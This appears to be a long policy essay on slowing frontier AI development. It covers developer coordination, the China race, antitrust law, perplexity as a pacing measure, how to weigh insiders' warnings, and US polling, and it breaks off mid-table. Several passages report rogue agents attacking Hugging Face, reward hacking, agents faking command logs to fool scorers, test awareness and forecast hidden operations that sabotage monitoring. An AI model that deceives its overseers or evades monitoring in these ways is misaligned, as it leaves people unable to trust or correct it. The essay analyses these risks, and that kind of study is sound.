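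Verification is harder than a payoff table suggests, because the information that would reassure a rival could also help it catch up. Anthropic redacted much of METR's October assessment for this reason. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. A similar arrangement might work for pacing, since a rival needs to know only whether Anthropic is keeping its promise. But the rival would have to trust the evaluator, and Landemore and Tang doubt that it would trust one brought in by a developer to judge that developer against limits the developer had chosen.

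### The argument about China

Landemore and Tang describe a race among American developers within a larger race between the United States and China. The race with China is the best excuse for the race among developers, because "if we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding rules.

Anthropic has argued for staying ahead of China as firmly as anyone. In a paper setting out two scenarios for 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules that govern it. It says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient, and mainly need to avoid squandering it by helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Amodei repeated in November that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and gave this as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause.

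In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. It isn't obvious how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, since manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh these factors.

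That last objection is the most serious, because Amodei's own fear is a reason not to race. If a model might escape its developer's control, being the first to build it is worth much less, whichever country the developer is in. A lead is still useful if the leader uses some of it to work on safety. Amodei seems to accept this. By Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues in his November essay that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz, who is usually much more critical of Amodei, agrees with him here.

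The argument about China supports limiting how long the United States slows down alone, but not refusing to slow down at all. The argument also weakens as the American lead grows. Amodei wants to protect that lead with export controls while also seeking Chinese cooperation on safety, and the two aims interfere with each other. Export controls make it harder for China to race, but they also give its government a reason to think the United States wants to win. In a stag hunt, that belief makes the other side race.

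### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement among American developers would be much easier to reach, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by the leading AI companies to release better products more slowly looks a lot like such an agreement. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

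Good intentions are a poor defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The court held that the society could not defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled that year. Developers who slowed down for safety would have a far better motive than the carmakers, but a court would still ask why competitors were deciding together what the public could buy.

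Congress could get around the problem by exempting agreements on AI safety, or the government could set the pace itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose an exemption and call the industry's request for one "a ruse". They would instead structure the companies' safety talks until Washington has leaders willing to take charge.

"Ruse" is a strong word for the request as Amodei makes it, since he also wants legislation that would bind his own company. But there is good reason to be wary of an exemption, because companies that may lawfully discuss how fast to train their models could easily move on to release dates, prices and which newcomers to keep out, and outsiders would struggle to tell a safety limit from an ordinary cartel. A law that sets the pace directly would avoid most of this, because companies would not need an agreement with their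 competitors. Antitrust law also cannot explain why a developer does nothing, because although it blocks a private pact, it lets a company slow down on its own and generally lets competitors lobby together for a law that would slow them all.

### Measuring the pace

Any agreement, private or public, needs a definition of "too fast". On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a measure. A language model reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came *i*-th, its loss over *N* tokens is the average of −ln *pᵢ*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. Lower perplexity is better, and a model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

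Pachocki supports using perplexity as a measure because he thinks that most of what a modern AI system can do comes from pretraining, and that perplexity tracks how well pretraining has gone. OpenAI tests each model on some of the company's own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5's loss on this code was about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be.

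Small differences in loss therefore matter a great deal, and OpenAI's loss is now falling quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

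Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The developers would then set another limit, and so on. On November 30, Altman and Brockman put the idea of limits at the center of OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also praised commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Competition does both, but it is also why nobody wants to slow down alone.

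Kaplan welcomed the proposal on December 4 and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it. One difficulty is that each company measures loss on its own code, so the two curves can be compared only by shape, not by height, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

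The companies also divide text into tokens differently. David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 108. If one company divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 180, the first reports a loss of 0.90 per token and the second 0.60. Under a single limit, the second company would have to stop much earlier for no good reason. An outsider could fix this by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing the loss by the number of characters, but developers would have to give the outsider access.

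Kaplan's more fundamental objection is that loss doesn't measure the capabilities that reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A developer could obey a limit on loss and still make its models more capable with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be the more dangerous way to do so. The July attack on Hugging Face somewhat supports this warning, because it was probably a case of reward hacking.

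Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence on how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the result also holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, which would be worthwhile, since METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. But Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over, and developers would put more effort into everything the cap didn't cover, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

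Perplexity still has advantages over the main alternative, a limit on computing power. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power would not account for those gains, whereas perplexity reflects the ones that occur in pretraining. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for use alongside other measures. These could include Anthropic's proposals, such as the share of AI research that AI performs, which is closer to what Kaplan and Amodei are worried about.

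Any measure would give rivals little assurance if each developer reported its own score. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, while Kaplan's reply calls for evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI had separately promised to admit such evaluators in September, so it could presumably let them measure perplexity too. Until it does, rivals deciding whether to slow down can rely only on what OpenAI reports about itself.

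## Whose warnings and reassurances deserve belief

A rival developer can hire engineers to judge what OpenAI reports about itself, but most people have to decide whom to believe about AI without being able to follow the technical arguments or inspect the models. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could reasonably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what other experts think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

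Laypeople usually cannot tell whether an argument's technical premises are true, so arguments are of limited help in deciding whom to believe. Laypeople can notice when only one side of a debate answers objections, but Goldman warns that skilled debaters can look better informed than they are.

Agreement helps only if the experts are at least partly independent of each other. Let H be the claim that AI is dangerous, and suppose that expert X believes it. Learning that Y believes it too should raise a layperson's confidence only if

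P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false).

Suppose Y agrees with X 80% of the time when X is right. If Y agrees just as often when X is wrong, Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right, and neither is the agreement of a thousand people like Y. If Y agrees only 40% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement doubles the odds that X is right.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whether to trust an expert. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. Nobody can have a track record of predicting human extinction. But a developer's employees can witness how its models behave and how carefully its staff check them, so they deserve more belief when they report what they have seen than when they predict where it will lead.

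### What insiders have said

The July statement "Pacing the Frontier" is the largest warning from insiders, and a mild one. The signatories wanted tools for pacing AI development because they feared it might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praises the wording because it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. That helped the statement gather signatures, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of how dangerous the signer thinks AI is.

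A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted online as *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,134 signatories by July 28, the day the statement came out. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. In all, 267 signatories withheld their names. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Mowshowitz also reports a rough estimate by Andrew Trask, based on employee counts from LinkedIn, that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The DeepMind figure is especially rough because some of the Google signatories worked outside DeepMind. The 96% of staff who didn't sign are not evidence for the opposite view, since they may have disagreed or just been busy.

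The total is also a poor measure of expert agreement because the signatories included a recruiter and a salesperson, who have no special knowledge of whether AI can escape human control. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also signed, and their signatures are much stronger evidence.

The signatories' limited independence is a bigger problem. Nearly half of those who signed on the first day worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed and which attracts people who already worry about AI. Many of them might have signed even if the worry were mistaken. Agreement across companies is better evidence, because researchers at OpenAI and Google work with different models and have no commercial reason to echo Anthropic. But they had all just read the same news about Hugging Face. It is safer to treat the statement as testimony from a handful of fairly independent witnesses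 than from more than a thousand.

Pachocki warned in September that developers had not solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, a more specific claim than the statement he had signed. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established". His testimony about OpenAI is about as good as testimony gets, because as chief scientist he sees the company's evidence directly, and he was admitting something that a company preparing to sell shares would rather not admit. On Anthropic and Google, he depends much more on what those companies choose to publish. His words "for much longer" also left OpenAI free to carry on for the time being.

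#### Coxon

Jacob Coxon gave up more money to give his warning than Pachocki did. He resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, and employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. "I left before any of my equity vested," he told Axios. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, but a warning that OpenAI is gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise their price. He did become famous, and a critical article in Fortune (2026) notes that he went on a media tour the same day. A cynic could call that a motive, though he could have sought publicity without giving up his equity.

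Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he says, but sincere people can be wrong. Some of his claims describe things he saw. He told Axios that models knowing when they are being tested is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", which fits what Girit and colleagues found when they had AI agents examine safety tests. He also described "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" among people justifying the race. His claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is a forecast, and four months at Anthropic gave him no special ability to predict that.

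The size of Coxon's audience does not make his warning more credible. Fortune suggests that his post spread so far partly because people were already anxious about the Hugging Face attack, data centers and jobs. That anxiety would explain a large audience whether or not he was right. He also signed the July statement, so counting the statement and his resignation as two warnings counts him twice.

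#### The New York hearing

On October 5, Coxon repeated his warning to the New York City Council, whose 51 members had all met to discuss AI and ten bills to regulate it. He said that AI now writes most of the code at the companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. He also thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control". *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that two other former insiders testified under subpoena. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said that developers are bad at spotting misaligned AI and getting worse, and warned that their safety fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later".

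Subpoenaed witnesses did not volunteer, but the council chose to summon well-known critics. Kokotajlo's claim is still easier to assess than Turner's. Kokotajlo pointed out that OpenAI took days to find out about the July attack, which anyone can check against the published timeline.

The council also questioned policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, none of whom could put a number on the worst-case risk. SpaceXAI ignored its subpoena. "We don't know" may have been an honest answer, since there is no accepted method for calculating the risk and the companies had not sent researchers. But a company that cannot estimate the worst-case risk cannot credibly assure anyone that it is remote. Anthropic's answer was also a little odd, because Amodei had told a journalist the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

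### How much a resignation proves

An invented example shows why a sacrifice like Coxon's should count for more than a company's warning, and how easily one can give it too much weight. Suppose someone starts out believing there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. A developer then issues a warning. The developer would do this with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not, because warnings also bring attention and influence. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the danger is real becomes

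(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%.

Now suppose that a particular researcher gives up valuable shares to resign in protest. The researcher would do this with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. Starting again from 20%, the chance becomes

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.10 = 60%.

The resignation is less likely than the warning whether or not the danger is real, but it is much better evidence of danger. It is six times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, while the warning is only one and a half times as likely.

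However, the second calculation works only if the researcher was picked in advance, and newspapers report on whoever resigned. Suppose the developer has ten such researchers, each deciding independently with the same probabilities. The chance that at least one resigns is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, if the danger is real, and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, if it is not. Learning only that somebody resigned then raises the probability that the danger is real from 20% to 38%. With fifty researchers, at least one resignation is likely either way (almost certain if the danger is real and 92% if it is not), so the probability rises only to 21%.

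If exactly one of the ten resigned and the other nine decided to stay, the same assumptions would even lower the chance of danger to 9%, less than half its starting value, because the nine who stayed had the same information and outweigh the one who left.

But an employee's decision to stay is weak evidence of safety, and this calculation gives it too much weight. People as worried as Coxon may stay because they think they can do more good inside, or because they need the salary. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, stayed and publicly supported Coxon. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

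It would help to know what everyone in Coxon's position thinks, including the people who left quietly. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements since 2023, including his resignation and the July statement. Nobody keeps a similar count of people who left because they found the worry silly. At least one famous person, Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, is in roughly that position and has been very public about his lack of worry. Coxon's resignation should probably shift a reader's estimate more than a company's press release would, but much less than from 20% to 60%.

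### The charge that warnings are marketing

Hubinger's post came a few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. According to Axios, many people saw it as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about AI, distinguishes several versions of the marketing charge. One is that saying a product could kill everyone makes it sound capable enough to be worth buying. Another is that talk of extinction distracts people from current harms. The most popular version concerns regulatory capture, in which a regulator or its rules come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. If only a few big companies seem safe enough to trust with AI, the government may shut out everyone else.

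Alexander calls all of these stories "clearly false". His best evidence is the timing of Amodei's statements, which makes it unlikely that Amodei invented the danger to sell Claude. In October 2013, Amodei was already discussing whether superintelligence might destroy humanity, in a debate with a 62-page transcript. He did not work in technology then, and Anthropic would not exist for more than seven years. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was talking publicly about whether AI organizations could be made to cooperate on safety.

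Alexander's other main argument is that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, with LeCun for the work behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and Bengio took up the same cause that year. Alexander goes a bit far in claiming that company employees are no more likely than anyone else to raise the alarm, since he compares no figures for the two groups. One of his examples, Paul Christiano, is also less of an outsider than he used to be. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a safety nonprofit, but he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Still, Alexander does not need the claim about employees. If many people outside the companies give the same warning, the companies' interest in selling AI cannot be the main reason for it.

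The talk of extinction has worked badly as a distraction. Axios notes that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centers. Coxon's post gave them another reason, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence. The distraction may still have been intentional, but a company that wanted less political attention would be unlikely to try it again.

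The capture charge is harder to dismiss, because it can be true even if everyone involved is sincere. Amodei may honestly believe that AI is dangerous and also favor, without quite noticing, remedies that suit Anthropic. His fears in 2013 support his sincerity about the danger but have no bearing on whether a particular rule would keep out newcomers. People who suspect capture should check whom each proposed rule would burden. They have much less reason to disbelieve the warning, because scientists with no company to protect give it too.

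Still, a developer's own warning is not strong evidence. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a delay in training, so caution does not always cost a company money. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes a gap between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct, including its decision in February to drop a voluntary safety commitment. One might expect people who believed there was more than a 10% chance of killing everyone to behave more carefully. But in the invented example, even a fairly self-serving warning raised the estimate from 20% to 27%. The charge that a warning is "marketing" is a reason to give it little weight, but not to conclude that it is false.

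### Outsiders who read the same facts differently

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July attack, wrote in a personal capacity about five things she had been wrong about beforehand, such as the number of agents and what they were after. She also described agents trying to falsify records of their actions. In about 7% of the records her team examined, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but humans might have read the same records.

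Cotra concluded that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. That operation could recruit newer models and sabotage monitoring while the company handed over more of its work to AI. She did not predict a takeover within six months, though some readers thought she had.

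She deserves a lot of belief about the 7%, because she was there and says plainly what she got wrong. Her claim of "more than halfway" deserves less, because it is a feeling about progress that nobody has a way to measure, and every step after the hidden operation could fail. A company might notice, or might not hand over its most important work. She does show that the later steps require only more of what the agents had already done, not a new kind of misbehavior.

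Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan draw a calmer conclusion. They are computer scientists known for treating AI as "normal technology", meaning that it will change society a great deal but gradually, as electricity did. In their view, the attack was mainly a security failure that existing control methods would have prevented. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) calls for companies to invest more in controlling agents and to be liable for what the agents do. They think extra money would do more good spent on restraining agents than on aligning them, and that it is better to defend against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, than to treat every rogue agent as the start of a catastrophe.

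Kapoor and Narayanan agree with Cotra about what happened, but they disagree most sharply about what the agents' poor hiding means for future incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan take it as support for their "continuity hypothesis", because the behavior came to light while the agents were still far from doing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. If dangers keep appearing early and small, society has time to respond. Cotra thinks the agents were hardly trying to hide from people and could easily have done better, so the next warning might not be so clear.

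The continuity hypothesis fits the July attack, but somewhat awkwardly. Hugging Face noticed the intruders before OpenAI knew they were its own agents. Hugging Face could not have exposed agents that stayed inside OpenAI's network, and Cotra worries about exactly that kind of hidden operation.

Kapoor and Narayanan make their view more credible by admitting mistakes. They write that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. These are large admissions, and in each case things turned out worse than they had expected. Their reassurance is also conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is some future discontinuity,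 such as one from recursive self-improvement. METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. A doubling is not a discontinuity, but it makes it harder to assume that one won't happen.

LeCun attaches no conditions to his reassurance. In an October interview, he called Amodei "deluded" and blamed the rogue agents on leaky sandboxes (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*; see also Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Kapoor, Narayanan and most security engineers would partly agree. But leaky sandboxes explain only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them then attacked another company. Better sandboxes would help as long as agents do not become much better at escaping from them.

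LeCun's scientific credentials are as good as anyone's, but his two fellow prizewinners disagree with him, so credentials can settle little here. His recent predictions look weak. In January he argued that the industry's concentration on large language models was leading it toward a "dead end", according to a summary by NYU (2026). In the following months, progress at Anthropic sped up and OpenAI's models solved open mathematical problems, which most people would not expect if the industry were heading for a dead end. He may still be right in the long run about what such models can never do.

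### Discounting reassurance too

LeCun also has a company. Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, that he had been raising $1 billion for it, and Alexander puts its value at $3 billion. The company stands to benefit if investors decide that language models are a dead end or if governments decide that AI research needs no special restrictions. This does not make LeCun insincere, since he probably founded it because he already believed these things. But Amodei can offer the same defense, and people who reject it from him should not accept it from LeCun either.

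Other reassurance also comes from interested parties. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon rejected the extinction warning after Coxon's resignation. The Pentagon buys AI from some of the companies Coxon was warning about. The chipmaker Nvidia responded to the Hugging Face attack by launching an alliance of more than 40 companies and organizations to promote open security tools. The newsletter Platformer described the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort to present open models as safe while regulators considered limiting them. But the alliance also had a real grievance, because Hugging Face had been unable to use the leading American models to defend itself.

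Most commercial pressure favors reassurance, as it does in medicine. In a 1999 study that Goldman cites, 38% of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. AI developers have an even more direct interest in finding their own models safe to release.

The same arithmetic applies to reassurances. Suppose an interested party would offer reassurance with probability 0.9 if there were no serious danger and 0.6 if there were. Hearing it would lower the earlier person's estimate of the danger from 20% to about 14%, a modest change, like the rise caused by the self-interested warning. The reassurance deserves the larger discount, so it is a mistake to ignore Anthropic's warnings because the company profits from AI but believe it when it says that its latest model is safe.

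Experts can have interests other than money, and Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because outsiders find them harder to see. Researchers may exaggerate the importance of their findings to attract funding. Similar biases could affect AI safety organizations, whose donors give because they think AI is dangerous, and academics who have built their reputations on the idea that AI is normal. A layperson who cannot correct precisely for these biases can still give extra weight to people who say something inconvenient for their own side, as Pachocki did in his admission about alignment and Kapoor and Narayanan did in listing their mistakes.

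### How large the danger is

Surveys can reach researchers who haven't resigned or given interviews. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led the newest large survey of AI researchers, which dates from 2024. According to Alexander, it covered 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, mostly academics without ties to companies. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

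The survey is good evidence that concern extends well beyond a few companies, but it is less useful for measuring the danger. The question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the figure for extinction alone could be much lower. The answers also predate the events of 2026. Alexander guesses they would be higher today, which is plausible.

Some participants in earlier rounds objected to the questions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen or what the AI could do. Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think the risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She also wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* to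 answer doubts about the method. Both have a point, because a vague question can reveal that people are worried but won't produce precise percentages. Forecasting humanity's fate also requires more than knowing how to train a neural network.

Specialists in such risks gave higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on preventing human extinction and similar disasters let the organizers publish their survey answers. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. They have thought about the question longer than most AI researchers have, but they attended the summit largely because they already considered the risk high, so their estimates partly reflect who was asked.

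Individual estimates vary even more, partly because people are estimating different things. Axios, Alexander, Stan and Forlini reported the following.

| Person | Possible outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | Human extinction | "Zero concerns" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | AI causes human extinction | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
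| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | AI takeover | About one in three |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI's board | "Doom" shortly after AI reaches human level | 50% |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | Humanity loses control to AI on the current path | Over 50% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | AI kills everyone | About 80% |

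Turner and Hubinger might not disagree, since AI could take over without killing everyone, and "over 10%" has no upper limit. One person's number can also change with the occasion, and Alexander quotes Hinton as saying 10% to 50%. Axios points out that among AI researchers, a 10% chance of doom can mean great uncertainty. If so, averaging the numbers would be a mistake, because many are not really measurements.

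Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, thinks the July statement hid this disagreement. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, he says experts disagree over whether AI has "a 2–20% chance or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilization". If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he adds, someone would close it immediately. Soares is right that even the low end of his range is alarming, but a 2% danger and a 90% danger could justify very different sacrifices. Agreement that a risk exists therefore doesn't support the claim that experts agree it is enormous, or that they agree it is manageable.

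Some of the warnings have dates, so more of the evidence Goldman values most may arrive soon. Cotra's six months end in late February 2027, and Amodei's six to twelve months for a swarm capable of taking over the internet end between March and September. Amodei's record already includes some false alarms, since Alexander describes him at OpenAI as constantly insisting that its work was too dangerous to release. Kapoor and Narayanan's hypothesis also predicts that rogue agents will keep coming to light before they do serious harm. All these predictions are harder to check than the prediction of an eclipse. Only a developer, or someone it lets in, can find out whether agents could hide inside its network, and a warning may look wrong because companies heeded it and improved their security.

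## What the public fears and whom it trusts

Most people will form an opinion about AI long before anyone can check these predictions. In polls of Americans from the autumn of 2026, most respondents said they were worried about AI, distrusted the companies' leaders and wanted development to slow down. These answers are evidence of what people fear and would tolerate, not of how dangerous AI is, and the percentages depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

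### Extinction, misuse and jobs

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, contains the most alarming figure, with 73% of American adults concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat) and 25% not so concerned or not concerned at all. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 people from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). That margin covers only chance differences in who was sampled, and the wording of the question can easily affect the result more.

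Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction could reasonably be "very concerned" about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll that used a stricter question. Of 3,008 registered voters polled between May 29 and June 3, only 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Because the questions differ, the gap between that figure and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't mean that fear nearly tripled over the summer. A person who puts the chance at 10%, like many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2024, would probably count among Quinnipiac's 73% but not among Jain's 27%.

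Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents. The poll came two months after OpenAI's agents made the news and about two weeks after Coxon resigned, when rogue agents should have been most likely to top the list. The 52% may fear agents too, because the question made them choose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on September 18 that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But loss of control is not most people's main worry, and fixing it would not necessarily address misuse. A perfectly obedient model would reassure the 33% but might make things worse for the 52%, because it would also obey criminals.

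In June the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, asked likely voters directly about loss of control. Its paper, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), reports that 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. The figure is probably too high, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one combined two claims, so anyone who accepted only one had no good answer.

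More ordinary worries are at least as common. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on October 21 by a progressive polling project, asked people to pick their top two concerns. Safety and security came first at 44%, ahead of the economy and society at 35% each. But "safety and security" covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so the 44% figure doesn't separate people who worry only about scams from those who expect extinction.

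It isn't clear whether young or old people are more worried about AI. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier and above the 39% for all adults. The AI Policy Institute found the reverse, with 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. The two organizations asked different questions and surveyed different groups. The AI Policy Institute recruited likely voters from online panels that anyone can volunteer for, and young people who vote and volunteer for surveys may be unusual.

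### A big worry with a low priority

Just 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, while 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. About 2% both expected extinction and named AI, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% named AI. Given rounding, these shares are practically the same, so believing that AI will probably kill everyone made almost no difference to how much people prioritized it.

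*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives three reasons why warnings of catastrophe fail to move people: they avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. These reasons are plausible, but a simpler explanation is possible. Answering "likely" to a pollster commits a person to nothing, and some of the 27% may have been expressing a general dislike of AI. Others may believe catastrophe is likely but think no politician can do anything about it.

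AI has since become a higher priority. Navigator asks people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, and the share picking AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue gained as much this year. AI now ranks about level with crime and taxes but far below healthcare (41%), jobs and the economy (44%), and the cost of living (61%). The midterms probably contributed to the rise, since candidates in both parties were campaigning against data centers.

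A politician can therefore safely support AI regulation but may not lose many votes by doing nothing, so broad public support has less influence than its size suggests.

### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Pollsters have asked about the speed of AI in several ways. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked whether AI is developing too fast. It polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Its panel was recruited by random sampling, which is generally more reliable than using volunteers. Quinnipiac, polling on almost the same days, asked what American AI companies should do. The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 to choose between pairs of policies, with a margin of error of 4.2 points.

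| Pollster | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
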